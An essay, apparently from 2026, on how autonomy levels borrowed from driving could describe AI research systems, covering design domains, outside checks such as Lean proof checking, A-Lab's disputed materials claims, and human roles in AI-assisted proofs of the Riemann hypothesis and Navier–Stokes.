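Epoch AI's task list already comes close to this for AI research, since its first category, Decide, covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. A company could report a 4 for running experiments and a 1 for deciding, and readers would learn that machines do most of the work while people decide its direction.

This is the best of the three replies, but decisions about the question don't all happen at one stage. The chemists might notice the blue compound while running an experiment and realise that it matters while analysing the data. A rater who rated the project stage by stage could easily record that turning point as analysis.

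The grade also depends on what the rater counts. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's categories and measured it in tokens. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest in January, and technical help and monitoring runs then grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share.

This pattern doesn't show whether people choose the questions, because planning would be a small share of the text even in a laboratory where agents made every decision. An instruction to abandon a project takes one line, while the code for its replacement may run to thousands of lines.

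Counting decisions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

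These sessions involved all kinds of coding, and "planning" included choosing an approach and deciding what counts as done, as well as choosing what to do. The figures therefore don't show what share of research questions Claude chose. But they suggest that people and machines direct projects together in practice, so a yes-or-no entry for who chose the question would be too crude.

The same data partly support a single ladder. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. If freedom to plan and the ability to work for long stretches usually rise together, using one number for both loses less information. But coding sessions with a handful of instructions are weak evidence that the same holds for research projects lasting years.

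### What a research system's design domain would contain

A grade for choosing the question still doesn't specify the conditions under which the system is reliable. In driving, the operational design domain lists those conditions, and according to SAE International, a feature works as designed only when all of them are met at once.

Le Houx applies the idea to experiments at shared facilities, where a Level 3 instrument operates within stated environmental, physical and safety limits. King's account of present systems is a starting point for research more generally. According to King, people largely determine in advance a system's instruments, materials, measure of success and permitted actions, as well as the language in which it can express hypotheses.

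For the chemists' original project, all of this would fit on a page. A robot might be allowed to use 12 catalysts, eight solvents and 11 temperatures from 20 to 120 °C to find the highest yield. Software can check each planned experiment against this list of 1,056 combinations before the robot runs it. The description is no longer adequate when the project shifts to studying the blue compound.

| | Searching the 1,056 combinations | After the question changes |
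|---|---|---|
| Goal | The highest yield of one product | To identify the compound, explain it or find a use for it |
| Permitted experiments | Any combination on the list | Depends on which goal the chemists choose |
| Measurement | The amount of product | Possibly one that needs an instrument the laboratory doesn't own |
| Sign of leaving the domain | A setting off the list, or a broken heater | A result that makes another question more interesting |

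Nobody could have filled in the last column before the compound appeared. Once the chemists settle on a new question, they can write a new list, and the robot will have a usable design domain again. A level would then apply to the work before and after the question changed, but not to the decision to change it.

The chemists could instead write a very broad domain at the start, such as any chemistry that their equipment can perform. This would describe what the robot can physically do, not the conditions in which it makes good choices. A car designed for freeways can use one it has never visited because freeways resemble each other. Some research questions also resemble each other, so a laboratory could reasonably list the kinds on which it has tested its system, such as improving a yield. But whether an unknown compound deserves two years of work depends on what other groups already know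 and what the compound might be for, and testing the robot on yields gives little evidence of how well it can judge either.

Removing the limits altogether, as Level 5 does for driving, raises a different problem. A typical driver can serve as the standard for driving because ordinary drivers can use much the same roads. Scientists have no comparable range of fields in common, and an excellent crystallographer may not be able to do research in yeast genetics.

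A system also has to detect when it is leaving its domain. King wants an AI scientist to recognise problems outside its validated range and ask for help or an independent check. Le Houx describes instrument software that would compare measurements with a simulation of how the sample should behave, and treat a departure from the prediction as a possible discovery. If the data fell outside the model's confidence bounds, the software would immediately return control to a person.

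The system therefore investigates a moderate surprise but hands over control after a large one. This is a sensible fallback when equipment is expensive. However, the handover comes at about the point where the research question may need to change, so the autonomy level describes the system's work only while the original question still applies.

The yield-seeking robot might not hand control to a person at all. If it measures only the amount of the intended product, the blue compound appears only as a slightly low yield. The software would then try another catalyst, without having left its design domain or made a mistake in its assigned task.

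### Who set the direction in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

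The milestone measures how large a task the system can finish. A better intern might handle tasks that take weeks and still have no say in which tasks it gets. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The agents already accounted for most of the hours, but people still set the priorities.

People also steered much of the work within the tasks. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI defines the next milestone, the automated AI researcher, more loosely, as a system that advances deep learning and alignment under supervision. The definition doesn't specify how much the system would choose its own problems.

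Anthropic has tried to measure one part of research judgment directly. It wants to know how close Claude is to designing its own successor, a prospect Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported in June. The test used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour that led the work off course before it recovered, for a total of 129 moments.

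Various Claude models then proposed a next step based only on the work from before the detour. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's best model in November 2025, before the sessions took place, won 51% of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

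The two results amount to about 66 and 83 wins out of 129 moments. Each percentage has a sampling error of eight or nine points either way, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose the test moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, which gave any sensible alternative a good chance. The 64% therefore does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that every research decision belonged to one of these two groups, and that Mythos Preview also won 20% of the second. It would then beat researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions had room for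 improvement.

Anthropic used the second set to check the judge for bias. The result rules out a judge that always favours Claude, but not one influenced by hindsight. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had worked out, but no one had tried Claude's suggestion, which might also have led to a detour. Hindsight doesn't easily explain why a newer model did better on the same moments, though, so the rise from 51% to 64% is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

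Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can choose whole problems. In every session, someone had already decided what to investigate, and the models only had to choose how to proceed. Anthropic had also picked the moments when a decision was needed, which a researcher has to notice unprompted. An equivalent test for the chemists' work would be to stop the robot and ask Claude which catalyst to try next. That would not test whether Claude would have noticed the blue compound or thought it worth spending two years on.

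Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment in choosing goals. The company also suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The rise in the next-step results is some evidence for this, but only for choices within an investigation. To test judgment in choosing whole problems, Anthropic would need to compare the projects its researchers pursued with the ones they turned down, but the rejected projects have no results to judge.

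## Whether levels work when success is judged late

Even when a team finishes a project, months may pass before anyone can tell whether the result is right. The driving levels assume much quicker feedback. Levels 3 and 4 make sense only if the driver or the system notices a failure while there is still time to respond.

### What a fallback needs

Fallback, whether by the person at Level 3 or the system at Level 4, begins with a signal that something has gone wrong. In the September 2026 edition of J3016, SAE International summarises Level 3 as automated driving in which a person must drive after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". If the system misses a failure and the person can't perceive it, nobody takes over.

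Regulators try to make sure the driver notices the alert. A rule on automated lane keeping from UNECE, a United Nations body that regulates vehicles, requires the car to suspend any display the driver is using for something else as soon as it signals her to take over.

Level 4 adds the requirement that the system reach a safe state without a person's help. A Level 3 car may sense a failure and pull over by itself, but it might not manage this on a bridge with no shoulder, an example from the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). If the person doesn't respond either, the 2021 text from SAE International allows for a last resort such as stopping in the lane.

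J3016 lets what counts as a safe state vary with the type of failure and the conditions at the time. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that if a car only has to do whatever its damaged system can manage, any car that reliably stops somewhere qualifies as Level 4, and Level 3 disappears as a separate category. For example, a car that hits a deer may lose the sensors that would show whether its path to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in a lane of traffic may then be the best it can do. The essay proposes failing that car, because it would judge a car by where a working system could have stopped it, given the road and the condition of the rest of the vehicle.

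The same argument applies to a research system that judges its results by its own score. It can always meet a standard that depends on what it can detect. Someone has to set the standard independently of the system, which in research means using an outside check, such as a physical measurement or a proof checker.

The research equivalent of pulling over is to withhold a claim. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, does this often. Feng and colleagues report that it answered fewer than 60% of the problems in a set of PhD-level exercises, and that more than 82% of those answers were correct. They suspect that many researchers would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, because experts have little time for checking. This fallback covers only the failures that the agent detects. A wrong answer that passes the agent's own check reaches the researcher without a warning.

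### A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory that Le Houx puts at Level 5, measures how each product scatters X-rays as part of its experimental loop. Software then determines from the pattern whether the synthesis has worked.

The laboratory's creators reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) that the laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 predicted targets in 17 days. With some human intervention, the total rose to 43. Chemists at Princeton and University College London examined all 43 and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none of them was new.

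Much of the dispute concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Two metals may each occupy their own positions (an ordered arrangement) or share the same positions at random (a disordered one). The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered arrangements, but many real materials are disordered. An ordered version of a known disordered material could count as new, but only if someone shows that it is ordered. X-rays sometimes can't distinguish the two. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and disordered versions of one of A-Lab's compounds produce nearly the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues think the laboratory had probably made the disordered version, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

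They found at least one problem, and sometimes several, in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted the data to a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
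| The identification is right, but the material was already on record | 3 |

A-Lab detected some failures, reporting 15 targets as unmade. But Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must show both that the data match the target and that known materials don't explain the data equally well. The measurements came from outside A-Lab's software, but the software interpreted them, and without the second test it would count a known material that resembles the target as a success.

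The critics reconstructed the X-ray data from published graphs, which they admit is not ideal, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. In 2026 the laboratory's creators, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in *Author Correction*, published in the same journal as the original paper. They explain that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand and found that the platform had reached the right conclusion in 36 of the 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this second analysis.

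The correction largely settles the novelty question in the critics' favour. The two groups still seem to disagree about identification, perhaps because they set different standards of proof. Re-examining the same X-ray pattern is unlikely to resolve that disagreement for a compound like the one with tin and antimony.

The experiments took 17 days, the published challenge came about three months after the paper, and the correction took more than two years. This process resembles a carmaker's recall more than a fallback, because it corrects the record after other people have had time to rely on the result. It also leaves the laboratory's autonomy level unchanged, since A-Lab ran the same loop whether its products were new or already known.

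### Ideas that looked better on paper

A-Lab's critics could start from a measurement. When a system proposes a research idea, there is nothing to measure yet, so people usually ask experts how promising the idea looks. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. To test how reliable such opinions are, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people carry the ideas out.

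Forty-three researchers each received a randomly assigned idea about language software, without knowing its source. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced 24 of the ideas, and people produced the other 19. The researchers could adjust experimental details but had to keep the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, scored the papers and code from 1 to 10.

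| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher averages, but with only 43 ideas the difference could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that they were better. The difference becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, so comparing by idea is safer.

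Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026, so we can infer little about their ideas from the size of the drop. The finding about the reviewers is likely to last longer. Experts' scores for an idea were mostly weak predictors of the scores for the finished project, and AI ideas rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as papers.

This is awkward for a stage profile, which might give a system a high grade for forming hypotheses as soon as it can do so without help, before anyone knows whether the hypotheses are any good. Finding out took about 4,400 hours of skilled work for these 43 ideas. Even then, the reviewers could judge only a short paper and its code, not whether anyone would later build on the result.

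### A mathematics agent and 700 open problems

Mathematical results seem quicker to judge, because a proof is either valid or not and needs no experiment, but someone still has to read it. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran the agent Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that a public website then listed as open. Aletheia used a November 2025 version of Google's Gemini 3, and its built-in checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians took until about 21 December just to narrow these down for the specialists.

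Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but worthless, because the agent had read the question in a way Erdős plainly did not intend, often one that made it trivial. The other 13, or 6.5%, were correct and addressed the intended question. For each of these, the agent's own check had passed about 14 answers that were wrong or answered the wrong question.

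Nine of the 13 turned out to already have solutions in the literature. In five cases the agent had found the published solution, and in four it had apparently worked out a solution without knowing one existed. The other four answers were new, but two of them solved only part of a problem.

Even this count has changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports five new solutions and eight known ones from the same run. The difference is probably the 1980 problem that resembled a Chinese exam question, which Feng and colleagues now leave out of their own results. They call their count an upper bound because other old solutions may turn up. One problem had been solved in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without its authors realising it. Experts could establish within weeks that the 13 answers were correct, but there is no date by which anyone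 can be sure that an answer is new.

The 6.5% figure is also a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, Aletheia attempted ten research-level problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published, in two runs using newer versions of Gemini. Both runs answered the same six problems and left the other four unanswered. For each of the six, a majority of the experts consulted judged at least one answer correct. But one run got four right and the other got five, so getting all six right depended on experts who could identify the correct answer when only one run had it.

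AI has since solved Erdős problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the solutions to three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. Five AI models had up to 72 hours and $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two, and the others solved none. These problems are much harder than the earlier ones, and the percentage covers every conjecture attempted, so the low score doesn't mean that AI had got worse since December. Counted the same way, Aletheia's 13 answers are about 2% of 700.

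### When a computer checks the proof

The models in that test had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A checking program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement supplied, uses only permitted assumptions and passes a fresh check by Lean's core software. A model fails if it runs out of time without an accepted proof, so its failure is clear immediately.

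The comparison with driving works well here because the check doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work, and its outcome is known before anyone relies on the result. An agent could work unsupervised for days, and the worst outcome for the mathematical record would be no proof. Human refereeing is much slower. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another test in which 30 expert referees had to review 39 proofs written in ordinary language, with two or three referees per proof, and the organisers would have to repeat the effort for every new system.

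Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement expresses the question people meant to ask. If an agent proved a trivial reading of a problem, the proof would pass, much like the 50 valid but worthless answers from Aletheia. Bloom therefore reviewed the new formal statements before the test. In an earlier project, an AI agent tried 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős problems and settled nine. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, those nine unambiguously resolved only four of the original problems.

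A proof checker also does not assess novelty or importance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a group of Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, with proofs that another AI system translated into Lean. One of them was the problem from the Chinese exam, for which the proof was correct but contained nothing new to mathematicians. Even a solution to a truly open problem may be a small variation on existing methods, and experts may need time to decide whether it is. People agree in advance that a famous problem is important, as they did with the unit distance conjecture. Most research questions have no such reputation, which is one reason the mathematics levels grade significance separately.

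### How many research systems have an outside check

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) looked for outside checks across AI scientist systems. They screened 125 works, mostly about language-model agents from 2023 to June 2026, and read the full papers on 24 runnable systems. They based their autonomy levels on five axes.

| Axis | What it records |
|---|---|
| Initiative | Who selects the problem or the next action |
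| Judgment | Who decides whether a result is new, valid and well enough supported |
| Execution | Whether the system runs experiments without approval for each step |
| Iteration | Whether it revises its hypotheses in response to results |
| Accountability | Whether its developers disclose prompts, logs and human interventions |

The axes feed into a single ladder. An L2 system completes one stage of research by itself, an L3 system links several stages, and an L4 system forms a closed loop in which results influence the next step. L5, open-ended research, is an aspiration, and no system is listed there.

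Unlike the other ladders, Ding and colleagues' divides L4 by what drives the loop. A loop is *mechanical* if an internal score or similar measure triggers the next step, and *externally validated* if a physical measurement or an independent checker decides whether a result changes the next hypothesis. Nine systems reached L4. Seven had mechanical loops, and for an eighth the developers claimed a closed loop but released nothing that demonstrated it. The only externally validated loop belonged to CAMEO, a 2020 materials platform that predates language-model agents, in which a physical measurement determines the next experiment.

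Two other systems came close. ChatBattery, which searches for battery materials, had a laboratory synthesise its final candidate, but the experiment did not guide the search. MASTER, also in materials science, followed a computed score, and a human expert reviewed the outcome afterwards. A measurement during the search might stop a system from pursuing a bad idea for the whole project. A check at the end comes too late for that, though it can still stop people from believing a bad result.

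One in nine is not an estimate of how common outside checks are, because Ding and colleagues added CAMEO by hand as a contrast and concentrated on computing research, which leaves most self-driving laboratories outside their sample. The more informative result is that none of the language-model systems at L4 had an outside check in the loop. A standard benchmark with known answers, which some developers might count as an outside check, is a reasonable test of skill but can't show that a new scientific claim is true.

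The validated category may also be too broad. A-Lab, which Ding and colleagues discuss only as background, would seem to qualify because X-ray measurements determined what it tried next. Its case suggests that the category should also require something other than the system under test to interpret the measurements.

If nobody checks a result during the project, other scientists have to check it later, and they need records to do so. Twenty of the 24 systems came with published code. Only nine came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run, and only nine papers reported any method for checking that the output was new. CAMEO's developers released none of these materials, so even a system with a strong check inside its loop may be hard for outsiders to examine.

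The level assignments are uncertain. One person coded all the systems from the full papers, and a second person recoded ten of them from abstracts alone. They agreed on the autonomy level for only half of the ten, but on which materials the developers had released for 90%. Abstracts often omit the details needed to assign a level, so the disagreement doesn't show that the original levels are wrong. It suggests that readers can't reliably work out a system's level from the abstract, which is all that many of them read. Ding and colleagues treat their levels as coarse labels for this reason.

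### Stating the check with the level

Driving levels don't certify performance, but fallback is part of what defines Levels 3 and 4, and a fallback is useless if nobody can detect the failure. If a research level allows people to stop checking, its definition therefore needs to include the outside check that replaces them. Without it, the level is as incomplete as a driving level with no design domain. Lower levels don't need this because a person still checks the work.

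How soon people can check results also affects which level a system deserves. In *AutoResearch AI*, L3 requires results that are credible without routine human checking. The paper finds high autonomy more believable in fields where people can verify results quickly than in fields where validation comes late. The same software might therefore reach L3 in programming but only L2 in medicine.

A useful statement would be short. It would name the check, who or what interprets it, when the verdict arrives and what remains unsettled.

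| | Proof in Lean | A-Lab's original claims | A research idea in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Lean verifies every step | X-ray measurement | Experiments, then expert review |
| Who interprets it | An independent program | The laboratory's own software | Reviewers who don't know the source |
| When the verdict arrives | On submission | After each synthesis | After a project of up to three months |
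| What remains unsettled | Whether the statement matches the question, and whether the result matters | Whether a known material explains the data | Whether anyone will build on the result |

Developers in slow fields may have little to enter except that other scientists will eventually try to reproduce the work. Stating this is still useful because it lets readers know that the system can finish a project long before anyone knows whether it succeeded. Developers could also specify how to treat results in the meantime. For instance, A-Lab's products could have remained candidates until a chemist had ruled out the known materials.

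## Whether one level can represent scattered human steps

An outside check can show that a result is right without showing who found it. The proof checker Lean accepts a valid proof whether a mathematician supplied the central idea or only named the problem.

In driving, one level can describe the person's role because that role doesn't change during the trip. For example, nobody drives a Level 4 car inside its design domain. A research project may also run unattended for days, but its result may depend on a choice someone made at the start, a correction in the middle and a selection at the end.

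The driving standard's rule for occasional human help gives odd results in research. A car stays at Level 4 when a remote worker saves a few minutes by telling it that the object ahead is an empty bag, because the worker is only advising. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who tells an agent which method to try is only advising, since the agent still does all the work, even though the choice of method may be the discovery.

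### Why a count of human steps misleads

Counting what people do is an obvious way to capture scattered steps, but it can miss which step mattered most. Suppose an agent works on a proof for a week, and a mathematician sends it 40 messages. In 39 of them, she tells it to keep going. In the other, which takes her two minutes to write, she tells it to drop its approach and borrow a method from another field, and the method works. She would look closely involved if we counted her messages and almost absent if we counted her hours, but neither count would show that the proof depended on that one message.

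Even when a person chooses the research question, an AI may end up answering a different one. Anthropic describes an attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, but found a different result as an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

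In their survey of AI scientist systems, Ding and colleagues recorded each system's autonomy level and, separately, the points where people step in.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, one of two Anthropic mathematicians who examined that by-product, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude. His note about the work, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a change of roles partway through.

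Alpöge led at first. The plan was to combine two ideas that appeared together in a much simpler problem of the same kind, and Alpöge steered the work to the real situation that most resembled that problem. Claude then took over much of the invention and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials, relies on multiplicity. For instance, the polynomial (x − 2)³ equals zero three times over at x = 2, which can be detected by differentiating it. Whole numbers have nothing like differentiation, so the argument had no obvious counterpart for them. The toy setting suggested a substitute, a chain of *theta lifts*, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would mimic multiplicity.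 Claude proposed the length of the chain, √X lifts for a sum of length X, or 1,000 lifts for a sum of length one million. Alpöge reports tens of equally striking suggestions.

The outside check was very strong. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files of the Lean proof and running them through Lean's core software. A second checker, written independently by other programmers, also found no errors. People were still needed at this stage to confirm that the formal theorems state the Riemann hypothesis.

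Opinions differ about how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, goes further, arguing that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Marcus quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

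Google DeepMind's autonomy grades for mathematics, H (human), C (collaboration) and A (autonomous), can serve as a single scale. The Riemann proof gets a C if Alpöge's guidance was essential, as Alpöge's account suggests. The account isn't neutral, but Alpöge has competing interests, standing to gain credit as the mathematician while working for the company that sells Claude.

The record is unclear on several points. Alpöge writes that the toy setting "led us" to examine chains of theta lifts, which doesn't show whether the person or the model thought of them. Marcus describes months of joint work, while the timeline that Mowshowitz summarises covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. That timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement about a related determinant, so another company's AI may have supplied part of the starting point. The proof itself does little to clarify these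 points. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

### Navier–Stokes and a disputed method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

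OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes fairly fully what people did. On 1 September, the company's researchers heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups of agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. They also assigned easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents answered the Euler question in about 50 hours, which surprised the researchers.

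The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents to it from the others, gave them the Euler solution, and later switched them to a further-trained version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The winning group of about 10,000 agents received such guidance. It had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

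These human decisions would make up a tiny share of all messages. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, so even 1,000 instructions from people would be less than 0.04% of the total. Yet the decision to move agents after the Euler result may have determined which problem they solved.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, has questioned where the method came from. He and Alpöge had been working on related equations with AI tools from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair had used a specific method on a related problem. He found the resemblance suspicious because very few people were pursuing the outside-force approach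 and because the pair had put their drafts into Codex. But he doesn't claim to know whether OpenAI used their data.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour about the pair's work prompted its effort, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before the pair released it, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result involves no outside force.

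A public source could explain some of the resemblance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a solution from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they produce a breakdown. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's version needed an irregular outside force, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet and may have found this published work by themselves, so a similar method doesn't show that they had seen the other team's drafts.

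Building on published work wouldn't lower the AI's grade, since mathematicians get credit for theorems that build on earlier work. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, made a similar point about OpenAI's solution to the unit distance conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine, he noted that the model used difficult mathematics developed by people, but thought it right that no human had received credit for the solution itself.

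Going by OpenAI's account, the Navier–Stokes proof probably gets an A. Feng and colleagues gave the eigenweights paper the same grade, even though people had picked the problem, because Aletheia produced all the mathematics, using techniques from a field unfamiliar to the people who had posed the question. People also wrote the final text, because Feng and colleagues hold that only a person can answer for a paper's contents.

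The grade drops to C if people relayed an essential mathematical idea. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between the teams of agents. If the agents produced those ideas and Codex selected them, an A still seems fair. If a researcher recognised the one idea that mattered among thousands of pages of failed attempts, a C is easier to defend. A C would also be right if the method came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work, but no public evidence establishes that it did.

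The two sides also disagree about their private talks over credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies trying to strip one of the mathematicians of credit for his own work, and has apologised for one remark. Those talks came after the proof, so they can't change its grade, but they show that a grade can depend on who describes the work. Buckmaster says OpenAI first presented the model as having received little more than the problem statement, and that the work of a whole team emerged as the conversation went on. Anyone grading the proof from the first description alone would have given it an A.

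### The two results stage by stage

A stage profile can show where people stepped in. Epoch AI wrote its grades, from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous), for research on AI, but they work fairly well for mathematics. The grades below are rough estimates from the public accounts.

| Stage | Riemann: what people did | Grade | Navier–Stokes: what people did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Alpöge apparently chose it | 0 or 1 | Researchers chose the Millennium problems after hearing rumours | 0 or 1 |
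| Finding an approach | Alpöge chose which ideas to combine and where to apply them | 3 | Researchers assigned versions of the problem | 4 on OpenAI's account, lower if the method came from outside |
| Working out the proof | Alpöge's share is unclear | 3 or 4 | Researchers moved agents and had insights passed between groups | 4 |
| Putting it into Lean | Alpöge worked with Claude, in unknown shares | Unsettled | No human help reported | 4 or 5 |
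| Writing it up | Alpöge wrote a short note | Unsettled | OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the text | Unsettled |
| Choosing what to do next | Alpöge discussed the timing of the release with Anthropic's leaders | 0 or 1 | Researchers turned to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result | 0 or 1 |

The profile is more informative than a C and an A. It shows Alpöge contributing mainly to the approach, and the OpenAI researchers mainly to choosing problems and directing effort. It also reduces the effect of missing information, since the dispute with Buckmaster mainly affects one row.

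But a profile doesn't show how much each stage mattered. "Choosing what to do next" gets a low grade in both columns, though for Riemann it covers the date of an announcement and for Navier–Stokes a decision that may have led to the proof. A stage can also contain several human steps, and its overall grade doesn't show individual corrections.

Mathematicians have a similar problem with authorship, which is also one label for many contributions. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions. AI now separates these roles, and AI companies have responded differently. OpenAI signs its recent mathematical papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists people.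 These bylines reflect company policy more than who did the work. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, requires more specific disclosure. A named person must take responsibility for each paper and state how much of the text AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

### What the authors reported at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, asked authors to fill in something close to a stage profile. It was the first conference with AI agents as both main authors and reviewers. It let human co-authors offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but expected the AI to do the coding, figures and writing.

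*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the checklist and its results. Authors gave a letter to each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the data and interpreting the results, and writing the paper. An A meant that people contributed at least 95%, a B that people contributed 50 to 95%, a C that AI contributed 50 to 95%, and a D that AI contributed at least 95%. These letters are unrelated to Google DeepMind's. The conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48.

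| Answers across the four stages | All submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| D at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| C or D at every stage, including the row above | 56.7% | 55.3% |
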